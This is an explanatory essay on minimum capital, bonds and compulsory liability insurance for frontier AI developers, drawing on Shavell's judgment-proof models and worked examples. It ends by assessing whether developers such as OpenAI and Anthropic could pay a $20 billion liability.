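# Minimum capital, bonds and compulsory insurance for harm from frontier AI

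## Why liability fails to deter a developer that cannot pay

Under a financial responsibility requirement, a party must show that it can pay damages up to a set amount before it may carry on an activity. Drivers, operators of hazardous waste sites and owners of nuclear reactors face such rules in the United States. Several legal scholars now propose them for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer could comply using its own capital, a posted bond, liability insurance or some less familiar instrument, and the choice affects how carefully it works and who pays after an accident.

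Minimum capital, bond and insurance requirements are meant to address a weakness in liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes. A court can order a company to pay any sum, but victims can collect only what the company has. Economists and lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it could not pay in full the damages a court might award. This depends on the size of the harm as well as the party's assets, so even a large and profitable company is judgment-proof against a large enough accident.

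### Too little care, too much activity

A company whose power tools injure buyers soon loses customers, whether or not anyone sues. But when an AI system breaks into the computers of a business that never bought it, the developer loses no customers. The law professor Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who aren't customers, so customer demand is too weak a motive for safety. Liability is meant to supply that motive by making the developer pay for the victim's loss.

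Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets does work that carries a 1% chance each year of an accident causing $10 million of harm to strangers. The expected harm, which is the loss times its probability, is $100,000 a year. A firm that could pay in full would count all of that as a business cost. This firm can lose only $1 million, so its expected liability is $10,000 a year, and it has no financial reason to consider the other $90,000.

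A developer that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause will take too little care. Suppose a safety measure costs $20,000 a year and halves the chance of an accident. It reduces expected harm by $50,000 a year, so it is well worth its cost to society. But if the developer can pay for only a tenth of the harm, the measure lowers its expected liability by only $5,000 a year, so the developer leaves it out.

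The firm will also do too much of the risky work. Suppose the work earns $40,000 a year before any damages. Even with the safety measure, the work would cost society $70,000: $20,000 for the measure and $50,000 in remaining expected harm. The firm ought to stop, but it continues because its expected liability is only $10,000.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, uses driving to distinguish care from activity. Care is how cautiously one drives each mile, and activity is the number of miles. For a frontier developer, care would include guarding a model against theft and containing it during tests, and activity would be how many powerful models it trains and how widely it releases them. Safety regulation can correct the level of care without correcting the level of activity. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that a firm that obeys every safety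 rule still pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it keeps too strong a reason to engage in the activity.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the general form. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of harm at that level of care, h the size of the harm and y the firm's assets. Society's cost is x + p(x)h. The firm's cost is x + p(x)·min(y, h), because it can lose no more than its assets. A firm that can pay in full adds care until −p′(x)h = 1, when one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. A firm whose assets fall short of the harm stops at −p′(x)y = 1. In the example, y is a tenth of h, so a precaution must cut the risk ten times as much per dollar before this firm will pay for it as it would for a firm that can pay in full.

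Liability gives a developer that cannot pay even less reason to take precautions that would make an accident smaller. Cutting the damage from $10 million to $2 million would save victims $8 million but save the firm nothing, since either amount would bankrupt it. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that once an AI disaster is big enough to bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance, the developer has no financial reason to care how much bigger it gets.

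The economist T. Randolph Beard showed in 1990 that a poor firm could in theory take too much care. Money the firm spends on care is money that victims might otherwise take after an accident, so the firm in effect gets care at a discount. Trout, following Shavell, sets this effect aside for catastrophes because the discount is smaller when an accident is less likely. At a 1% risk, the discount is about one cent on the dollar, which is trivial beside a tenfold loss of incentive.

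A firm also partly controls how many assets it has to lose. James Boyd's *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (2001) describes companies that avoid retaining earnings, stay small or shelter money overseas so that less can be seized. Boyd cites work by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, who compared the number of small US firms in 1967, before courts routinely applied strict liability, with the number in 1980. They attributed a 20% rise in small corporations to the wish to escape liability. Other economic changes between those years could also have affected the number, so the figure is better evidence that liability had this effect than of how large the effect was.

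Such a firm will not solve this problem by buying insurance voluntarily. At a fair price, full cover for the $10 million accident would cost $100,000 a year, and $90,000 of that would pay for losses that its victims would otherwise bear. In Shavell's 1986 model, a risk-neutral firm that cannot pay for the full harm buys no insurance. This is why there are proposals to make insurance compulsory.

How far this applies to frontier developers depends on how large the accident is. Weil argues that the largest harms AI could cause greatly exceed the developers' liquidation value, roughly what selling everything they own would bring. For smaller AI companies, a much smaller harm would exceed that value. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes many sellers of automated legal services as early-stage companies with limited funds, and notes that sellers often limit their liability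 to users by contract.

### Strict liability and negligence

Strict liability requires a party to pay for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, while negligence requires it to pay only if it took less than reasonable care.

A poor firm has a stronger reason to be careful under negligence than under strict liability, because reasonable care removes its liability instead of only making it less likely. Faure (2006), in *Economic Criteria for Compulsory Insurance*, gives the example of an injurer with assets of 200,000 who might cause harm of 1,000,000. Proper care would cost 10,000 for a loss of 1,000,000, but only 2,000 for a loss of 200,000. Under strict liability the injurer spends 2,000, because it can lose no more than 200,000, whereas under negligence it spends 10,000 to avoid liability altogether.

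Faure concludes that insolvency becomes a problem under negligence only when care costs more than the injurer owns. That seems to understate the problem for rare disasters. In Shavell's 1986 model, an injurer with few enough assets acts negligently even if it could pay for care. If a court counted the $20,000 safety measure as reasonable care, the firm with $1 million would still do better to stay negligent, because taking the measure would spare it an expected liability of only $10,000.

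Negligence also does not discourage firms from doing more of a risky activity, since a firm that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm it still causes. Weil stresses that this problem applies to AI. After a road accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, it would probably not consider whether a developer should have trained and released a poorly understood model. Reasonable care is also hard to define while AI safety remains an unsolved technical problem. Weil therefore wants strict liability for frontier AI. However, insolvency weakens deterrence more under strict liability than under negligence, and Faure thinks strict liability is efficient only with some guarantee that the injurer can pay.

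### A ceiling on what a firm owes, a floor under what it can pay

A liability cap limits the damages a party can owe, while a financial responsibility requirement sets a minimum amount the party must be able to pay. People often confuse the two because both appear in statutes as a sum of money, sometimes the same sum.

Suppose the $10 million accident happens either to the firm with $1 million in assets or to a rival with $50 million. The law may cap liability at $3 million, require each firm to show it can pay $3 million, do both, or do neither. The small firm meets the requirement by adding $2 million of insurance to its own assets (ignoring the premium).

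| Law | Victims of the $1 million firm receive | Victims of the $50 million firm receive |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $1 million | $10 million |
| Cap only | $1 million | $3 million |
| Requirement only | $3 million | $10 million |
| Both, at $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |

A statutory liability cap of $3 million does not affect a small firm that could not have paid that much anyway. It gives a rich firm the incentives of a firm with only $3 million to lose, so it weakens deterrence in the same way that a lack of assets does. A capital, bond or insurance requirement instead raises the amount the small firm can pay and leaves the rich firm exposed to the whole loss.

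Nuclear law limits liability and also requires insurance. Faure and Skogh (1992) explain in *Compensation for Damages Caused by Nuclear Accidents* that international conventions make the licensee of a plant strictly liable but limit the amount. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the industry's liability and requires reactor owners to carry insurance. Weil proposes that AI developers be required to carry a minimum amount of insurance but remain liable for harm above that amount.

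### The tools

When a firm covers harm with its own capital, it pays first and its owners bear the loss. A minimum asset requirement is a financial responsibility requirement that a firm can meet only with its own assets. Self-bonding is a looser version, in which a firm meets a bonding duty with its own promise to pay, on the strength of its accounts. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allows something close to this at hazardous waste sites. One test in EPA's *Financial Assurance Requirements for Hazardous Waste Treatment, Storage and Disposal Facilities* requires a sound bond rating and a tangible net worth that is above $10 million and at least six times the estimated closure costs. The promise is reliable only while the firm's finances remain sound, and Boyd observes that environmental regulators have not traditionally been strong at auditing corporate finances.

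A cash deposit puts the money beyond the firm's reach in advance, usually with an independent trustee. The firm still bears the loss, but nobody has to pursue it for payment. A letter of credit has much the same effect without tying up the firm's cash. A bank promises to pay when the regulator demands the money, and the firm must then repay the bank. If the firm has failed by then, the bank loses whatever it cannot recover.

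A surety bond has three parties: the principal, who owes a duty; the obligee, whom the bond protects; and the surety, which issues the bond (North Carolina Department of Insurance, *Surety Bonds*). If the principal fails in its duty, the surety pays a set sum and may then recover it from the principal. The surety loses money only if the principal cannot repay, so according to Boyd it sets its price mainly by the principal's risk of bankruptcy. Bonds suit duties of known size, such as capping a full landfill. They are less suited to AI because the harm that people fear from it is mostly of unknown size.

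Compulsory liability insurance requires a firm to hold insurance that pays third parties whom the firm harms. The insurer pays first, up to a maximum called the policy limit. It ordinarily bears that loss itself and spreads it across its customers through premiums, so it has to judge the hazard as well as the firm's credit. In the running example, full cover costs $100,000 without the safety measure and $50,000 with it, so the firm now saves money by taking the $20,000 measure. The cover and the measure together cost $70,000, which still exceeds the $40,000 that the work earns, so the firm gives up the work, as it should have done from the start. This assumes that the insurer can see whether the measure is in place. If it cannot, insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that the firm takes less care because someone else bears the loss. Shavell's comparison of insurance with asset requirements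 depends on whether the insurer can observe the firm's care.

A captive insurer is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. When the captive pays a claim, its owner bears the loss, so the arrangement is close to self-bonding unless the captive has passed the risk on to outside insurers. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, would bar frontier developers from using pure captives to meet any insurance mandate.

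A mutual insurer is owned by its policyholders. After an accident, the common fund pays first, and all the members bear the loss through higher premiums later or through a retrospective premium, which they owe only if one of them has an accident. US reactor owners are already subject to retrospective premiums. Weil suggests that sharing liability in a similar way would give each AI developer a stake in how careful its rivals are.

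Investors in a catastrophe bond put up money at the start and earn interest for the risk of losing some or all of it if a defined disaster occurs. Their money is paid out first, and they have no claim against the firm for the loss. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose such bonds for AI risks too extreme for traditional insurance.

### Compensating victims and deterring harm

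Lawyers tend to defend compulsory insurance as a way to protect victims. Faure, writing as an economist of law, does not count compensation as a goal of accident law, and suggests that a government worried mainly about victims should consider requiring potential victims to buy their own insurance. The disagreement matters for design because a policy can achieve either compensation or deterrence without achieving both.

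A scheme can pay for harm without deterring it. Most US states set up public funds to clean up leaks from underground petrol tanks, and paid for them with taxes on petrol. Boyd criticises this because the tax did not depend on how safe an owner's tanks were, so a careless owner paid no more than a careful one. Prison sentences may deter managers whose company has nothing left to lose, but they do not compensate victims.

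Weil thinks the Price-Anderson cap makes sense only for a legislature that cares mainly about compensation. Stronger deterrence can also leave the people it protects worse off. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability for AI could reduce risk but raise those people's cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth.

Compulsory insurance can improve compensation for victims while weakening deterrence. Shavell imagines an electric utility worth $200 million whose nuclear plant could do $1 billion of harm, and an insurer that cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators. If the law makes the utility buy a $1 billion policy, victims can collect in full, but the utility gains little by paying for better training. Without the policy, victims can collect at most $200 million, but the utility has more reason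 to pay for training because it could lose everything it owns.

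## Asset requirements or compulsory insurance in economic theory

If a large policy would make Shavell's electric utility less careful, a legislature could require more assets instead of more insurance. Shavell compared the two rules in 2005 and found that insurance is better if the insurer can observe how careful its customer is, but that either rule may be better if it cannot.

### Who an asset requirement keeps out

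In Shavell's 2005 model, each person decides whether to take part in a risky activity and, if so, how much care to take. As before, x is the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, h the harm and y the person's assets. The model adds g, the person's gain from taking part.

The law holds everyone strictly liable, so a participant minimises x + p(x)·min(y, h) instead of society's x + p(x)h. People take part if their gain g at least equals their own minimised cost, although they should do so only if g at least equals society's. The government can see what people own but not their gains or their care, so it cannot order the right precautions and has to use wealth as a rough guide to who will behave well.

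An asset requirement bars anyone whose assets fall below a set amount. In this model, any benefit comes from keeping people out, because the requirement makes nobody richer and does not change how careful the remaining participants are. The poorest people would pay for the smallest share of the damage, so they take the least care and are the most likely to take part when they should not. When a state such as Texas makes oil producers post bonds, the effect to look for is therefore the exclusion of some producers.

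The asset requirement also bars some people whose gain exceeds the harm they would be expected to cause, even with their low level of care. In 1986, Shavell gave the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of losses, but so rarely that the expected loss is about $100,000. An operator willing to pay $100,000 for the right to run the plant ought to run it. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would stop that operator if it owned only $1 million.

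Some asset requirement is worth having if and only if E(g) < p(0)h, where E(g) is the average gain from taking part, p(0) is the chance of an accident when a participant takes no care, and h is the harm an accident causes. A requirement just above zero excludes only people who own nothing. They have nothing to lose, so they always take part and take no care. On average, each of them gains E(g) and causes expected harm of p(0)h. If the gain is larger than the expected harm, excluding them is a mistake, and excluding richer people would be a worse one, because richer people are more careful and more selective about taking part.

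The test uses the average gain of the whole population because Shavell assumes that gains are unrelated to assets. If poorer firms tended to have less valuable projects, a requirement could be worthwhile even where the population as a whole fails the test.

The best asset requirement is always below the full harm, h. People whose assets are just short of h would pay for nearly all the damage they did, so they take nearly the right amount of care and seldom take part when they should not. Admitting them therefore causes society almost no loss, and some of them have gains well above the harm they would do. How far below h the requirement should be depends on how gains and assets vary across the population, so the theory does not give a figure.

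### Letting insurance count

Most of the statutes that Shavell examined let a party make up a shortfall in assets with insurance. If z is the required amount, π the premium and c the coverage, a party may take part when

y − π + c ≥ z.

The premium reduces the party's assets because the party pays it before any accident happens. A party with assets of at least z buys no insurance, and any other party buys the minimum the rule requires.

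If the insurer can observe care, a fair premium is p(x)c, the coverage times the chance of an accident at the party's actual level of care. A party that must insure then behaves as if it owned z, and chooses x to minimise x + p(x)z. For someone with $100,000 who could do $1 million of harm, a precaution that lowers the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $100 without insurance. With $500,000 of cover, the same precaution saves $500 on the premium alone.

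When insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement always beats the best asset requirement. Suppose the best asset requirement is $1 million, and that the chance of an accident is 1% at the level of care people would take with $100 million at stake. Replace the asset rule with an insurance requirement of $100 million, for which the full premium is $1 million. People with less than $1 million still cannot take part. People with more than $100 million behave as they did before. But those in between now take as much care as if they had $100 million to lose, and some whose gains never justified the risk drop out. The new rule shuts out nobody that the old one admitted for lack of money, and it makes the behaviour of the middle group better. (If the harm is less than $100 million, a requirement equal to the harm does better still, because its premium is lower and more people can afford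 it.)

Even so, the best insurance requirement may be less than the full harm, because some people who should take part in an activity cannot afford the premium for full cover. Someone may benefit greatly from driving but lack the cash to insure against the worst crash. This matters less for firms, whose gains come as money and which may be able to borrow against them. Shavell concludes that firms that can borrow in this way should have to insure against the full harm, provided that the victims are strangers and insurers can observe how much care the firms take. He also assumes that insurers have no administrative costs and will sell as much cover as the law requires. The second assumption is much bigger for a $100 billion accident than for a car crash.

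The proviso about strangers limits how broad a requirement should be. Shavell (2002), in *Minimum Asset Requirements*, studied firms that may injure their own customers. Those customers bear any loss the firm cannot pay for, so they buy a product only if it is worth its price plus the loss they expect to bear. A firm with ample assets can charge more, which gives it a reason to publish its accounts. Once the richest firms do this, customers assume the worst about any firm that doesn't, and nearly every firm ends up disclosing. An asset requirement then protects nobody and excludes some efficient small firms. This argument does not apply when an AI system attacks a business that was never the firm's customer.

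### When the insurer cannot observe care

If the insurer cannot tell whether a customer is careful, it has to charge careful and careless customers the same premium. Shavell identifies two reasons why buying cover then makes the customer less careful.

Insurance can lead people to take less care for two reasons. The first is the usual moral hazard. A person with $200,000 who faces a $100,000 liability would lose $100,000 without insurance, but only $20,000 with $80,000 of cover. The second applies when the accident would ruin the person with or without insurance. Suppose the same person faces a $1 million liability and buys $500,000 of cover for $30,000. An accident would still take everything the person has, but after the premium that is only $170,000, so the person takes a little less care.

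Shavell's 1986 model predicts that injurers would take no care if they had to buy insurance covering the whole harm, because they would have no reason to. Shavell later noted in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* that real policyholders keep some incentive, because insurers charge more after a claim. That incentive is weaker for disasters so rare that no firm has a claims record.

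Compulsory insurance may still be the better rule, because it makes participants pay for more of the harm they are expected to cause. Shavell illustrates this with an activity that has a 10% chance of doing harm of 100, however careful anyone is. A third of people would gain 15 from it and the rest would gain 5. Since the expected harm is 10, only people who gain 15 should take part. An asset requirement has to reach 50 before it deters those who gain 5, and it then bars everyone with less than 50, including people who would gain 15. If participants must instead insure for 100, the premium is 10, so people who gain 5 choose to stay out and anyone with 10 to spend can take part.

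He also constructs a case in which an asset requirement works better than compulsory insurance. A precaution costing 2.49 reduces the chance of the same harm from 15% to 10%. A person with assets of 50 will take it, because it lowers their expected loss by 2.50, but a person with assets of 20 will not. An asset requirement of 50 therefore admits only people who take the precaution. An insurance requirement low enough for the poorer group to meet may let in people who take no care, while one high enough to deter them forces the richer group to pay premiums. Those premiums leave the richer group with less than 49.80 to lose, so the precaution costs them more than it saves.

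This proves that insurance can do worse, but the margin is tiny because the careful people were within 0.01 of giving up the precaution anyway. If an accident would bankrupt the firm even with insurance, insurance reduces care only through the premium, which is small relative to the firm's assets when the accident is rare. The danger is much greater when the policy is large enough to prevent bankruptcy.

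An insurer may also find out after an accident how careful the policyholder was. Shavell points out that the insurer can refuse to pay if the policyholder did not take the precautions the policy required, which gives the policyholder the same incentive as a premium based on care. This suits voluntary insurance better than compulsory insurance, because a refusal would leave victims unpaid when the firm has no money of its own.

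Observing a firm's precautions also costs money. Feess and Hege, in *Environmental Harm and Financial Responsibility*, model a manager who can hire auditors to prove to an insurer or lender that a plant is safe. The manager will do so if the premium falls by more than the audit costs. In their model, if a firm chooses to be monitored, requiring it to cover the full harm works better than requiring it to cover any part of the harm. The case for full cover therefore depends on how much it costs to check a firm's precautions, which is in dispute for frontier developers.

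Insurers can usually observe how much customers engage in an activity more easily than how carefully they do it. Shavell's examples are miles driven and gallons of oil shipped. An insurer that charges by the mile or gallon can discourage excessive activity even if it cannot tell how careful the customer is.

Governments have occasionally banned liability insurance instead of requiring it. The Soviet Union did so, apparently for fear that insurance would weaken deterrence. A ban can make a risk-averse firm more careful if it would otherwise have bought cover from an insurer that could not observe its precautions. A risk-neutral firm that could not pay for the harm would not have bought cover anyway, so a ban would not make it more careful.

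### A worked example

Suppose a frontier developer has $20 billion in assets and could cause an accident that costs strangers $100 billion. A precaution costing $300 million a year would reduce the yearly chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution lowers expected harm by $500 million a year, so it is worth taking.

Without insurance, the developer can lose only its $20 billion. The precaution saves it 0.5% of that, or $100 million a year, so the developer does not take it.

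Now suppose the law requires the developer to buy $60 billion of fairly priced cover from an insurer that can observe whether the developer takes the precaution. The precaution cuts the premium from $600 million to $300 million. An accident would still exhaust the policy and take everything the developer had left, so the precaution also reduces its own expected losses by nearly $100 million. The total saving is about $400 million, so the developer takes the precaution.

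If the insurer cannot observe whether the developer takes the precaution, it charges $600 million either way. The developer then has $19.4 billion left to lose, and the precaution saves it 0.5% of that, or $97 million. The developer therefore declines the precaution, and it has slightly less reason to be careful than it had before it bought the policy.

Even if the insurer can observe the precaution, the developer won't take it if the policy is too small. With $20 billion of cover, the developer would save $100 million on the premium and almost as much on its own expected losses. The total, about $200 million, is less than the precaution costs. The developer would need about $41 billion of cover for the savings to match that cost.

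| What the developer holds | Yearly saving from the $300 million precaution | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion of assets, no cover | $100 million | No |
| The same assets and $60 billion of cover, care observed | About $400 million | Yes |
| The same assets and $60 billion of cover, care not observed | About $97 million | No |
| The same assets and $20 billion of cover, care observed | About $200 million | No |
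| $60 billion of assets, no cover | $300 million | It breaks even |

Unobserved cover weakens the developer's incentive to take precautions more if the accident is smaller. Suppose the harm would be $70 billion instead of $100 billion. The precaution is still worth taking, since it lowers expected harm by $350 million. But the $60 billion policy leaves the developer only $10 billion to pay, so the precaution saves it just $50 million, half of what it would save without insurance.

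Yet even a policy whose insurer does not observe the developer's precautions could stop the developer from doing work that is too dangerous to be worthwhile. Suppose that, in the example of the $100 billion accident, the work earns $500 million a year before any damages. With the precaution, it costs society $800 million, of which $300 million is the precaution and $500 million is the remaining expected harm. The developer ought to stop. Without insurance it continues, because its expected liability is only $200 million. With the unobserved policy it stops, because it pays a $600 million premium and can expect to lose another $194 million from its own assets.

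### Raising the capital instead

The developer would also have enough to lose to justify the precaution if it held $60 billion of its own assets, and no insurer would have to observe its behavior. The precaution would then save it 0.5% of $60 billion, or $300 million, which equals the precaution's cost. With any more capital, the precaution would save the developer more than it costs. But the developer has only $20 billion, so a $60 billion asset requirement would lead it to take the precaution only if its owners put in another $40 billion, and would shut it down if they didn't.

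In Shavell's main model, people cannot add to their assets, so the rule can only exclude them. Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, studied firms whose owners can add equity. A minimum equity requirement then leads owners to invest more, and the firm takes more care because it has more to lose. The best requirement in that model is the most the owners can invest. That may still be too little. If the developer's owners could add only $15 billion, the developer would have $35 billion at stake, and the precaution would save it only $175 million.

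Shavell accepts that asset requirements should be higher when firms can raise capital, because the requirements then exclude fewer worthwhile firms. He still expects the best requirement to be below the full harm, because raising capital costs money. In the example, the precaution prevents $500 million of harm a year and costs $300 million, so society gains $200 million a year, or 0.5% of the extra $40 billion. If the owners give up more than 0.5% a year by keeping the $40 billion in the developer instead of investing it elsewhere, this precaution alone does not justify the requirement.

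### When care makes an accident smaller

All of these results concern care that makes an accident less likely. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) reworks the model for injurers who cannot change the chance of an accident but can limit the damage. A frontier developer can probably do both to some extent, by guarding a model against theft to make an accident less likely and by being able to shut the model down quickly to limit the damage.

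Under these conditions, a poorer injurer doesn't just take somewhat less care than a richer one. It takes none, since it expects to lose everything however large the accident is. It takes proper care only if its assets are at least

h(x*) + x*/p,

where p is now the fixed chance of an accident, x* the best level of care and h(x*) the harm that remains at that level.

In a variant of the worked example, the chance of an accident is always 1%, and the $300 million precaution reduces the harm from $100 billion to $40 billion. A developer with $50 billion could pay for the smaller accident in full. But taking the precaution would cost it $700 million a year, $300 million for the precaution and $400 million in expected damages. Doing nothing would cost it only 1% of its $50 billion, or $500 million, so it does nothing. Under the formula, the threshold is $70 billion, which is the $40 billion of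 remaining harm plus $30 billion ($300 million divided by 1%).

A regulator could easily set the requirement too low here. It might reasonably ask for $40 billion because an accident at a careful developer would cost that much. It would then admit developers with $40 billion or $50 billion, none of which would take the precaution and any of which could cause $100 billion of harm. Kim and Koh show that it can be best to bar every party below the threshold. In the example, barring them is best if developers with just under $70 billion that want to take part would gain, on average, no more than $1 billion a year, which is the harm they would be expected to cause. Shavell's advice to admit parties slightly too poor to pay fails here because it depends on those parties being almost careful enough, and in this case they are not.

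Kim and Koh also find that a regulator should usually set a higher requirement when insurance counts towards it, and never a lower one. Insurance lets poorer parties take part in the activity, and a higher requirement makes them pay for more of the harm they are expected to do. Kim and Koh conclude that allowing insurance is better than requiring assets alone whenever a requirement is worth having.

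Part of that conclusion depends on an unusual kind of insurance policy. Its proof assumes that moral hazard cannot arise because the chance of an accident is fixed, but it also lets an injurer keep any cover left over after paying the victims. A developer with $700 million could spend it all on $70 billion of cover, take the precaution, cause $40 billion of harm and keep the remaining $30 billion, which is its reason to limit the damage. An ordinary liability policy would pay only the $40 billion, so the developer would have no such reason unless taking the precaution lowered its premium. A fair premium would fall by just enough, from $700 million to $400 million, but only if the insurer could observe the precaution. Under an ordinary policy, the insurer therefore needs to observe care that limits the damage as well as care that prevents the accident.

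### Reaching lenders and parent companies

A government could also require a party with more assets than the firm to share its liability. The law already holds employers responsible for their employees' negligence, and it could likewise hold a firm's parent company or bank responsible for harm the firm causes. Shavell finds that this works much like compulsory insurance. A parent or lender that can observe the firm's precautions will insist on them, but extending liability to one that cannot may make matters worse.

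Pitchford shows that making lenders liable for accidents can make accidents more frequent. A lender that may have to pay for an accident charges more interest, which leaves the firm's owner with less to lose, just as an insurance premium does. In Pitchford's model, the most efficient policy is to make lenders liable for only part of the harm or to impose an equivalent minimum equity requirement, although lender liability may provide more money for victims.

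The result depends on competition among lenders. Feess and Hege cite a 1997 reply by Dieter Balkenborg, who found that lenders should bear more liability the stronger their bargaining position, and all of it if they can dictate terms. Feess and Hege themselves object that firms will arrange their borrowing to avoid liability. If only the firm is liable, it can replace its owners' equity with secured loans, which creditors can collect before accident victims receive anything. If banks are liable too, the firm can sell bonds to so many small investors that suing them would cost more than it recovered. Neither method works if the firm must show cover for the full harm before starting work, because the money for victims then no longer depends on how the firm has borrowed.

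## What frontier developers could pay today

A financial responsibility requirement changes nothing for a firm whose assets already reach the required amount, so its effect on frontier AI depends on how much developers could pay without it. In December 2025, Trout examined which of them could meet a sudden liability of $20 billion.

### The $20 billion test

Trout based the figure on how much coverage insurers can supply, to avoid guessing how much harm AI might do. The largest property and casualty policies, which cover airlines and nuclear operators, pay up to a few billion dollars each. A company can stack several, with each policy starting to pay where the one beneath it runs out. Trout estimates that a company can assemble at most $20 billion of coverage this way. All US property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of surplus (assets beyond what they owe), which has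 to back every policy they sell.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon pass the test easily because each has assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout expected the same liability to bankrupt most of the startups. Mistral, for instance, had annualised revenue (one month's sales multiplied by twelve) of about $30 million, and Cohere had about $100 million.

It was less clear whether the richer startups could pay. OpenAI probably did not have $20 billion in cash, and Trout could not tell whether its investors would put in more after a disaster or rush to sell. Anthropic was smaller, but Trout thought it too might be able to raise the money. xAI looked more likely to be able to pay, because its founder Elon Musk was worth about $374 billion and it controlled a supercomputer whose chips would be worth about $4 billion if the company owned them. But shareholders do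 not ordinarily owe a company's debts, so victims would depend on Musk choosing to pay from his own fortune.

### The same test in late 2026

Trout's figures date from mid-2025, when Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $2 billion and a valuation of about $60 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's pre-listing prospectus, reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone and $131 billion on hand. The listing in November raised another $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic should therefore have around $200 billion, or ten times what the test requires.

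The prospectus also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from an accounting rule that required Anthropic to raise the value of its convertible notes as its share price rose. The company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, although a loss of that size would normally suggest a company close to failure.

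OpenAI is in a weaker position. It spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion (Stan 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $10 billion (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), and Landymore puts its operating loss at $13.5 billion. It has not yet gone public, so it has published no prospectus showing its cash and debts.

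OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026). But Landymore cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target. Trout's test uses the same sum. OpenAI wanted the money for growth, and raising as much to pay the victims of its own accident would surely be harder.

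If developers could count their own assets, a $20 billion requirement would make no difference to the four giants or to Anthropic. It might affect OpenAI, and it would shut out most smaller startups unless they could buy insurance.

### What victims could collect

A developer's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, and victims cannot seize it. The developer can turn part of it into cash by selling new shares, but after a disaster the price would already have fallen, and buyers would know that their money would go to the victims.

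Revenue is no better a guide, because developers have promised much of it to suppliers. Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, by Mowshowitz's count. OpenAI's commitments through 2030 come to $750 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). If a developer failed, its suppliers could claim for broken contracts. Lenders with collateral would collect first, and accident victims would ordinarily share the remainder with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. If $60 billion remained for victims owed $100 billion and suppliers owed another $100 billion, everyone would receive 30 cents on the dollar, and the victims would get $30 billion.

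Much of the equipment a developer uses belongs to someone else. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* uses other companies' filings to trace some of the equipment Anthropic uses. One company bought Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt. Anthropic also pays SpaceX, which now owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters of data centres. None of this equipment could be sold to compensate victims. Either side can cancel the SpaceX agreement on ninety days' notice, so after a disaster Anthropic might also lose some of the computing it needs to keep earning.

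A startup's assets are mostly intangible. Trout lists algorithms, brands and the staff's unwritten knowledge, all of which are harder to sell in a bankruptcy than a building. A brand might be worth little after a catastrophe, and few buyers would want the model that caused it. Staff can leave for a competitor, because California does not enforce agreements that bar them from doing so. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to move to Microsoft.

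Cash is the most reliable of these measures, but developers plan to spend the cash they raise. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in 2026, according to Radar Digital, and Anthropic will need its $200 billion for the computing it has promised to buy. A regulator who accepted a strong balance sheet as proof of ability to pay would allow a form of self-bonding.

### What insurance developers hold

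Developers already buy ordinary business insurance. The policies most likely to pay for harm done by AI are technology errors and omissions cover, for faulty products and services; commercial general liability, for injury and damage to property; and occasionally cyber insurance. Trout reports that brokers told researchers such policies would probably pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those caused by chatbots' false statements. Weil adds that some insurers write cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies against chatbot errors.

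These policies pay little compared with the losses a catastrophe would cause. They usually limit payment for each underlying error as well as for the whole year. In Trout's example, a company with a limit of $5 million per claim suffers one data breach and faces 50 lawsuits over it, and the insurer pays at most $5 million for all 50.

Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents and that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic one. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic's insurers did not fully pay for even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises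 to cover other parties' losses whatever the amount. After a large accident, the parties holding those indemnities could compete with the victims for the same money.

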